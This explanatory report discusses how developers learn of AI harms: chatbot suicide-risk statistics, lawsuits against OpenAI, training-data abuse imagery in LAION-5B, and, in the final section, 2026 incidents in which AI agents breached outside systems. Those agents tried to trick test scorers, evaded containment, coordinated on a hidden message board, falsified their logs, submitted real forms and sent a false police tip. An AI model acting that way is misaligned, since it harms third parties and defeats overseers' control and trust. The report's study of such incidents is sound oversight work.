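n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the yearly risk without the chatbot and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With a risk of 14 per 100,000 and a rise to 15.4, the calculation goes as follows:

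1. The squared bracket is 2.8², or 7.84.
2. The two risks add up to 0.000294.
3. The difference between them is 0.000014, which squared is 0.000000000196.
4. Dividing the sum by the squared difference gives 1.5 million, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 11.8 million.

Each group therefore needs almost 12 million person-years, meaning 12 million people followed for one year or 6 million followed for two. Larger effects need far fewer:

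| Rise in risk | Person-years needed in each group | Expected deaths without the chatbot | Expected deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8 million | 1,650 | 1,810 |
| 25% | 2.0 million | 283 | 353 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 78 | 118 |
| 100% | 170,000 | 24 | 47 |

A study of twelve million people would need only 1.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but the researchers would also have to link each account to a register of deaths. That would be harder, because accounts often include only an email address, every country keeps its own registers, and few users have agreed to let anyone match their chats with death records. An independent body could do the matching and give the developer only the totals, much as NASA removes the names from pilots' reports.

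The two groups would also have to be alike in other ways that affect suicide risk, and a bigger sample doesn't ensure that. Suppose that 2% of people who don't use chatbots have severe depression that makes suicide 20 times as likely, and that 3% of users do, because lonely or distressed people are more drawn to chatbots. The suicide rate among users would then be 14% higher even if chatbots had no effect. A study of 12 million people in each group would probably detect that difference, which could be mistaken for an effect of chatbots.

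Random assignment would solve this problem. OpenAI could A/B test a feature that ends dangerous conversations and compare outcomes between the groups. Withholding a feature that staff believe saves lives would be hard to justify, but a company that introduces one gradually has a comparison group for a while anyway. Researchers could also count hospital visits for self-harm, which are roughly ten times as common as suicides in the United States. Detecting a 10% change in these visits would take about 1.2 million person-years in each group.

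### Studies of chatbots and mental health

The research so far measures milder outcomes over shorter periods. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the larger experiments, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare using one with not using one. It was also too small to detect an effect on suicide, because it covered only about 75 person-years, in which about 0.01 suicides would be expected.

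*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, a survey of about 20,800 adults, but it does not follow them over time. About a tenth of them used generative AI every day, and these daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms than those who did not use it. This result is equally consistent with chatbots making people depressed and with depressed people turning to chatbots.

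The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from a program built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to get immediate access to it or join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by an average of 6.1 points for those using the program and 2.6 points for those waiting. Some of that gap may come from the attention participants received or from their expectations. Staff also monitored the conversations, so we can infer little from the result about a general chatbot that a teenager uses alone.

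Doctors sometimes hear about harm that the developer can't see. In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have been harmful, for example by worsening delusions. This is probably an undercount, because a doctor would write about a chatbot only if somebody brought it up. The records don't prove that chatbots caused the harm, though the doctors knew the patients' histories and saw what happened to them after the conversations.

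### Eight states sue over safety claims

The attorneys general of eight US states have sued OpenAI on grounds that partly avoid the dispute over causes. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own courts on October 14, 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about its products' safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). To win under a consumer protection law, a state generally has to prove that a company misled the public, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

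The eight states' complaints against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that the models' flattery is a deliberate way to keep people using them, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. The eight new suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent findings.

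OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, it had introduced a version for teenagers with tighter safeguards and parental controls. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

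Average usage time can hide the users most at risk. Adam Raine was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, according to his parents' lawyers. If 1% of teenagers used it that much and the other 99% used it for 12 minutes a day, the average would be only about 14 minutes.

### Lawsuits as a feedback channel

A lawsuit gives a developer's senior managers a detailed account of a harm, which they can't easily ignore. But most harms never lead to a lawsuit, because somebody has to find the conversations, suspect that they mattered, and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the police there began to examine his devices and that his family heard nothing for three months. His father eventually reached American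 lawyers, who sued in October. The family had not previously been worried about ChatGPT.

The courts are slow too. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI in California, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By December there were 33 suits, and the two sides still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can claim strict liability, which requires them to show that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless.

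OpenAI made several changes long before any verdict. Lawsuits can also affect firms that haven't been sued. The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, argues that the Raine case could change the whole industry. There is a partial precedent in social media. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

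Trials can reveal records that a company would never have published. In a separate dispute, a jury threw out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, but the trial had already revealed a great deal about the company, a Washington Post reporter told Bennett (2026) in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Settlements often keep such records private. Garcia's case ended before a trial could show what Character.AI's staff had known.

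### Does liability discourage record-keeping?

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits makes the organisations best able to understand AI failures the most reluctant to document them. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand that account to the next plaintiff. He gives this as one reason why companies have not shared incident data as he had hoped when he started the database in 2018. Many firms instead collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged faults, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

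The incentive is real, and Workday faces a similar one in the hiring case, but it has limits. The Raines' lawyers built their case largely on messages from Adam's own devices, so OpenAI would not have escaped the suit by keeping fewer records. A company that chose not to look for dangers may also still lose, because the complaint relies on a rule that manufacturers must warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" when they made the product. OpenAI also published its estimates of users in distress two months after the Raines sued. Those were totals, which expose a company less than a written account of one death would, so McGregor may still be right about the records that engineers need most.

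He wants companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could work inside a single firm. American courts generally protect confidential communications with lawyers, but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still obtain the chats. But other developers and regulators would learn nothing. The pilots' reporting system avoids this problem by publishing anonymised reports, and airlines can still be sued after crashes.

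McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because officials already know how to collect reports of computer vulnerabilities and companies object less. Governments could add other harms once they have the staff and experience. Reports of deaths like Adam Raine's would therefore come later, though such deaths are among the harms that companies have the strongest legal reasons not to record.

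## Open image models and abuse imagery: copies that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users were in distress because their conversations pass through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no record of how people use it, because the model runs on other people's computers. Some people have used open-weight image generators to make sexual images of children, and the developers can't look up who did so, how often, or with which version.

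In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that a public dataset used to train several popular image generators contained known child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the dataset, withdrew it at once and published a cleaned version eight months later. Models already trained on the original stayed in circulation.

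### How Thiel found the images

The dataset, LAION-5B, was a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with a caption. LAION did not store the pictures, so anyone training a model had to download them from the original websites. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, used the dataset and helped pay for it, according to 404 Media.

Thiel (2023) found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in a dataset without having to look at the pictures, as described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from image files that their analysts have already examined. A picture whose hash is on a list is almost certainly one the analysts have seen. Thiel used cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies of a file, and perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's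 PhotoDNA, which also match resized or slightly altered copies. Thiel also used software to pick out new candidates, which outside organisations then checked.

According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could. Some of the pictures had come from mainstream social media sites.

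| Who counted | Links | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel, December 2023 | 3,226 | Suspected abuse material |
| Thiel, December 2023 | 1,008 | Working links to material that outsiders confirmed as abuse or likely abuse |
| LAION, August 2024 | 2,236 | Links that matched hashes from Thiel and two child-protection organisations |

Even the LAION count amounts to only about one link in 2.6 million. LAION calls it an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead by then. Calling it an upper limit seems too strong, because a picture that no hotline has examined has no hash to match. LAION also relied on exact hashes it had computed in early 2023, and only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes Thiel supplied matched its records. Some of the rest may be pictures that a website had since resized.

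### How the news reached LAION

LAION heard about the report from Bloomberg journalists one day before Stanford published it. LAION (2024) complains that the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months and should have warned it privately first, as security researchers usually do with software flaws. Tech Policy Press reports that Thiel started the work around September.

The complaint is reasonable, because a private warning would have given LAION time to take the links down before anyone went looking for them. But 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material in their public chat well before the report. LAION also didn't know everyone who had already downloaded the dataset, so only publicity could reach them all. The researchers could have warned LAION privately first and then published.

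LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It then obtained about 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. On August 30, 2024, it published Re-LAION-5B, which leaves out the 2,236 links that matched those hashes and tens of millions of others that its filters flagged as risky.

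People who had kept the old list could compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one lacked. LAION strongly urged laboratories to do this but could not check whether they did. The comparison does not reveal which few links are illegal, because the lists differ by tens of millions.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the same data also included ordinary photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, which companies had used for training without the families' knowledge. It reviewed fewer than 6,000 pictures, less than 0.0001% of the dataset, so there are probably many more such photographs. But it did not choose those pictures at random, so the sample cannot be used to estimate the total. LAION removed links that the organisation sent it.

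### The models already trained

Removing a link from a dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on the picture. Thiel was most concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the New York company Runway released in October 2022. He recommended that websites stop offering versions of it that lacked safeguards. In Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn also asks developers and hosting sites to remove such models.

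It was unclear who should act. Stability AI told reporters that it had not released version 1.5 and hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of the copies people had already downloaded, "We can't take that back" (Associated Press report in Fortune, 2023).

Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, on August 29, 2024, more than eight months after Thiel's report and the day before LAION published the cleaned dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company as describing the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, rather than as a response to Thiel's report. An unrelated group put a copy back on Hugging Face, where the model has remained available.

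Waymo could update its whole fleet because it owned the cars, but Runway had no list of who held copies of the model and could not change them. Stability AI's newer versions, trained on filtered data, did not replace the old one. A careful business may well upgrade, but anyone who wants a model without safeguards has good reason to keep the old file, so the fix tends to reach the people least likely to cause the harm.

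Nobody has measured how much the illegal pictures contributed to what the models can do. Thiel's group thought they probably had some influence, but the pictures were a tiny share of the data. Cleaning the dataset was still worth doing, because the children in those pictures suffer again each time somebody copies them. But a model trained on the cleaned data isn't necessarily safe, so developers still have to test it.

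Testing whether a model can make abuse imagery is legally awkward, since making such an image is a crime in many countries, even for the model's developer. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let authorised testers, including the IWF, check models for this ability.

### What a hotline can see

IWF (2026) announced that its analysts had found more AI-made child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images in those six months against 4,512 in 2025, which makes the monthly rate about 2.8 times as high. Most of the images showed girls, and most showed children aged seven to 13.

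These figures cover still images only. The 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), up 14% on the year before, is not comparable with the half-year figure. A separate IWF page gives 4,586 still images for 2025, which would make the increase 38% rather than 40%. These numbers count what analysts found and recognised, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the images have also lost the polished look that used to identify them as AI-generated, so analysts may mistake some of them for photographs.

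The first two of the six steps therefore work fairly well here. Someone notices the image, and often someone links it to AI. The third step usually fails because image files seldom record which model produced them. An analyst can get the image removed from a website and report it to the police, but usually cannot tell which developer to notify.

Victims know even less about how the images were made. Children in Britain can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have come from ordinary editing software, and a child cannot tell which.

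In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude images of girls at the school. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the girls had never used the app. In Perrow's terms, they were bystanders. A button for reporting bad answers, like the one in ChatGPT, would have been available to the boys, who wanted the images and had no complaint.

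Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. They found that harm appeared more often alongside misuse, weak rules or the way someone had deployed a system than alongside a defect in the model. This is only tentative evidence that telling developers about these harms would achieve little. Two researchers who classified the same sample of incidents agreed only moderately about the kind of failure, and Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional. Public reports also tend to leave out technical details, and a defect in the model is unlikely to be recorded if nobody knows which model was involved.

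### Establishing where a model came from

When investigators do get hold of a model, for instance on a suspect's computer or a sharing site, they may want to know what it was made from. Its name may not help, because people often rename derivatives, and a merged model has several parent models.

Hugging Face lets uploaders declare which model theirs is based on and whether they trained it further, compressed it or merged it with others. The site uses these declarations to draw a family tree for each model. But the declarations are voluntary, and someone who has adapted a model for an illegal purpose is unlikely to make one. Honest uploaders are often careless too. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, note that most descriptions of shared models do not accurately state which models they came from.

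The same paper offers a way around this when investigators have the model files. Further training usually changes a model's parameters only a little, so a derivative's parameters stay much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. The method measures the distances between many models' parameters and joins the closest models into a tree. It also uses statistical patterns in the parameters to decide which of two related models came first.

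If investigators can only send requests to a model, they can compare its behaviour instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed such a test for language models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Give the suspect model and the possible parent the same prompts, and record the next token that each one chooses.
2. Calculate the share of prompts on which they agree.
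3. Calculate the same share for the suspect model and several models known to be unrelated to it.
4. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent more than with any unrelated model, by more than chance would explain, conclude that it is a derivative.

Suppose that with 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the possible parent 70% of the time and with the nearest unrelated model 55% of the time. The formula from the hiring example gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 15-point gap is almost seven standard errors and is very unlikely to be chance. If the suspect agreed with the possible parent only 57% of the time, the gap would be less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

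In trials on more than 600 models, the test detected between 80% and 90% of the derivatives, and between 90% and 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The second figure depends on what share of the tested models are derivatives. For example, a test might catch 85% of derivatives and wrongly flag 1% of other models. Among 1,000 undeclared models, 300 of them derivatives, it would flag 255 correctly and 7 wrongly. If only 10 were derivatives, it would flag 8 or 9 correctly and about 10 wrongly. Investigators can therefore use such a test to check a suspicion they already have, but a match found by searching a whole website is much weaker evidence.

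An equivalent test for image models would have to compare images instead of tokens, and investigators could run it with harmless prompts, such as descriptions of landscapes. None of these methods helps a hotline that has only an image.

It could help to watermark images with a hidden pattern that software can detect but people can't see. Early releases of Stable Diffusion added a watermark in a separate step after the model had finished, so it is missing from images that people make with the model in other software. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues trained the watermark into part of the model itself, so that every image it generates carries a signature of 48 bits (zeros or ones).

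An image without the signature has a 50% chance of matching each bit. The probability that it matches at least 41 of the 48 is about 3 in 10 million, so a hotline that checked a million unrelated images would expect fewer than one false alarm. The signature still identified more than 90% of the images that carried it after nine-tenths of the picture was cropped away, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

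The error rates are impressive, but they apply only if the signature is still there, and people who control a model can remove it. It is also too late to add one to Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the copies already in circulation cannot be recalled. Even if a signature survived, it would identify the original model, while the harmful behaviour might come entirely from changes somebody made to the derivative.

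### Whether openness helps

LAION argues that this case shows the value of openness. Anyone could inspect its dataset, and Thiel did. Most developers of AI models do not publish their training data, so an outsider can't check whether it contains the same material. LAION thinks continual checking by outsiders is the best way to improve a dataset. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August 2026 makes a related argument about models, listing reduced risk among the benefits of open-weight AI, along with competition and wider access.

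Google's experience suggests that private checking can work too. The company trained its image generator Imagen partly on an earlier LAION dataset, and in 2022 it decided not to release the model after an audit found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google published that reason, Fortune reports, which could have warned other companies about data from the same source, but they released their models anyway. Thiel told the Associated Press that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market" because the field was so competitive.

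Critics reply that a discovery does little good if nobody can recall the model. When LAION published its cleaned dataset, Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" still available. Gupta (2024) warns that tools for running and adapting image generators had become simple enough for anyone with a laptop to use. On this view, feedback about an open model mainly improves later models.

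Both arguments are right, but about different kinds of openness. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because the data was public, and the old model stayed in use because its parameters were public too. A developer could publish its training data but keep the model on its own servers, so that outsiders could find faults and the developer could still correct them for everyone. Many companies instead let anyone download a model's parameters but keep its training data private. LAION gives Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as examples. Faults in such models are harder to trace, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

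Open parameters do have advantages for feedback, because outsiders can study a model that its developer has abandoned and repair their own copies without waiting for a fix. Chauvin and colleagues needed open-weight models to test their method for detecting changes in hosted models. But public data can spread illegal material as well as help people find it, so LAION now requires people to state their affiliation before downloading the new dataset.

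If a release can't be undone, developers should look for faults beforehand. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues for a similar reason that the American government's reviews of powerful AI models should include open-weight ones. Thiel's recommendation to check training data against hash lists applies the same idea and takes less work. The check would have caught the 1,008 confirmed items before anybody trained on them, assuming the hotlines already had their hashes.

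### Reporting by everyone in the chain

In October 2026, J. Nathan Matias, who studies online platforms at Cornell University, and the political scientist Baobao Zhang published *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to a new New York law that covers the companies that spend the most on training. They argue that developers of open-weight models can't see the harms that follow, so reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, to the organisations that adapt, distribute and use the models.

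The sites where people share image models would probably be the most useful reporters. A site can see who uploaded a derivative, which parent model the uploader declared and how many people downloaded it. If a hotline or the police identified a harmful derivative, the site could remove it, look for others from the same source, and tell the developer of the parent model. Nobody could force criminals to report themselves, and copies would still circulate privately. But the developer would at least learn that people were adapting its model in this way, which it might want to know before releasing the next one.

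In Britain, it is illegal to adapt an AI model to create child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one can bring up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can use this law without identifying the original model's developer, so an offender can be punished without the developer hearing about it.

Matias and Zhang also want common standards for incident reports, because reports that describe the same event differently are hard to combine. They want systems that make reporting easy, since some companies have an incentive to avoid it, and strong rules on investigators' conflicts of interest. No government has yet tried such a scheme for open-weight models. Matias and Zhang think the need is urgent partly because University of Toronto researchers showed in a June 2026 experiment that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm, a program that spreads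 by itself between machines.

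## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered other organisations' computers in 2026, the companies were running the models themselves, mostly in tests. They therefore had detailed records, whereas Runway had no record of who was running Stable Diffusion 1.5 or what they made with it. OpenAI and Anthropic still took between a week and about seven months to connect the events to their models.

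The models were working as agents. An agent carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses each step based on the last one.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in through its own monitoring, which uses AI to separate real signals from routine noise. Staff then used AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They concluded that a system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, and they reported it to law enforcement.

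Hugging Face could not tell whose model the intruder was using. It might have been a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed, or an open-weight model that had none. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert flagged strange activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Staff traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, nothing at that point connected the alert with Hugging Face.

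On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials (keys that give access to accounts and systems) among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys and learned that the company had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The matching keys could have come from two intruders finding the same leaked credentials, but the server name made that very unlikely. OpenAI told the public the next day.

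The agents had broken into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, so identification took seven to nine days. It also depended partly on luck, because the alert of July 19 came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure in a separate chain of events. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have learned of the first only when somebody at Hugging Face recognised the server name.

### Warnings that OpenAI already had

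OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around their restrictions several times before the break-in. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning on the research network. Responders linked the scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

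On July 5, after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked out an internal server, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and reported them to the maker of the server software. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. In early July, the leaders of incident response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant. Their staff seem to have treated the events of July 5 mainly as a server flaw, which they fixed. As with the close calls around Reagan airport, nobody with the authority to stop the activity had connected the three warnings, which together suggested that the agents would keep looking for a way out.

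### What OpenAI and METR published

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on July 21. A week later it added more details, including that the agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

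In its first statement, in July, OpenAI wrote that the models were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, because some of the software flaws in ExploitGym can't be exploited. If METR is right, removing the impossible tasks might do more to prevent attacks than hiding the answers better, which would leave the agents with the same reason to attack.

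Much of what happened has had no independent review. OpenAI set the dates and questions for METR's review, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier episodes in training and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. METR therefore did not examine why staff let the June test continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. That worry is understandable, but it gave METR a stake in what it found. METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent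 root cause investigations*.

The records have gaps. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning and actions. They were so long that it had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All of these changes were small, but an investigator who relies on an agent's log has to check it against something the agent couldn't alter, such as the victim's log. METR also doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12.

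### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 23 staff stopped all cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

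Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, a fictional target company shared its name with a real website, and Claude extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware.

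Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. They probably had less reason to look than Hugging Face did, because Claude used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, whereas agents took thousands of actions at Hugging Face over a weekend.

The first search used AI to read all 141,006 runs, which would have taken one person about 12 years of full-time work at ten minutes per run. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts.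 Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it missed no others. A search that detects only 80% of such incidents would still find all four 41% of the time, and one that detects half would do so 6% of the time. The four incidents also came from tests by the same partner, so they provide little evidence of how well the search would detect a different kind of incident.

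In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen odd network traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office noted that Anthropic had not addressed the question in its reply to an earlier letter. The question is a good one because a network log would have shown connections to the outside world even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

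The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found further cases when it tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test was small enough for people to read every run, which would be impossible with 141,006 runs. The institute published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October.

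### Visa applications and a false murder tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed events that were milder than the intrusions but had also gone unnoticed for a long time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it instead. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and according to an official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), nobody had compromised its systems.

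In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model reached a site where people can give Philadelphia police tips about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It submitted an invented tip, posing as someone who might know about the case.

Anthropic found these events in late September, while it was investigating what its models had done in tests and internal use. It told the State Department on October 8 and published an account the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds:

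- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting at data that a site had restricted to people with a token or a paid account
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's own web tool

Anthropic rates all of these as much less severe than the intrusions and as having had minimal effects.

The forms likely took so long to be discovered for several reasons. Filling in forms was the model's job, so the transcript of a real submission would look much like that of a practice one, apart from the web address. Anthropic was looking for intrusions in its summer searches, and from its September search it reported only cases at least as severe as the four it already had. The recipients had little reason to suspect a machine, since people also send incomplete applications to visa offices and false tips to police.

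| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer linked it to its model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth intrusion that Anthropic found | January | August | 7 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three intrusions | April | July 24 | 3 months |
| First visa application | May | Late September | 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | 7 to 9 days |
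| False murder tip | July 18 | Late September | 10 weeks |
| The other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 3 to 8 weeks |

The authorities in Philadelphia criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A reporting deadline like the one for driverless cars, which starts when the company receives notice of a crash, would have started only in late September. It would have shortened the last week or two of the delay but not the first ten weeks.

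Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal tests. The White House announced that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately, but its statement named no penalties. The reporting laws of the European Union, California and New York have their own definitions of a reportable incident.

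### Why the records were not enough

Hugging Face was the only victim known to have detected the agents by itself, and it had specialised monitoring. The developers had better records than any victim, but nobody was reading most of them. A transcript is useful feedback only if someone looks at it while the test is running or has a reason to search for it later. Anthropic searched its transcripts because of bad news from a rival.

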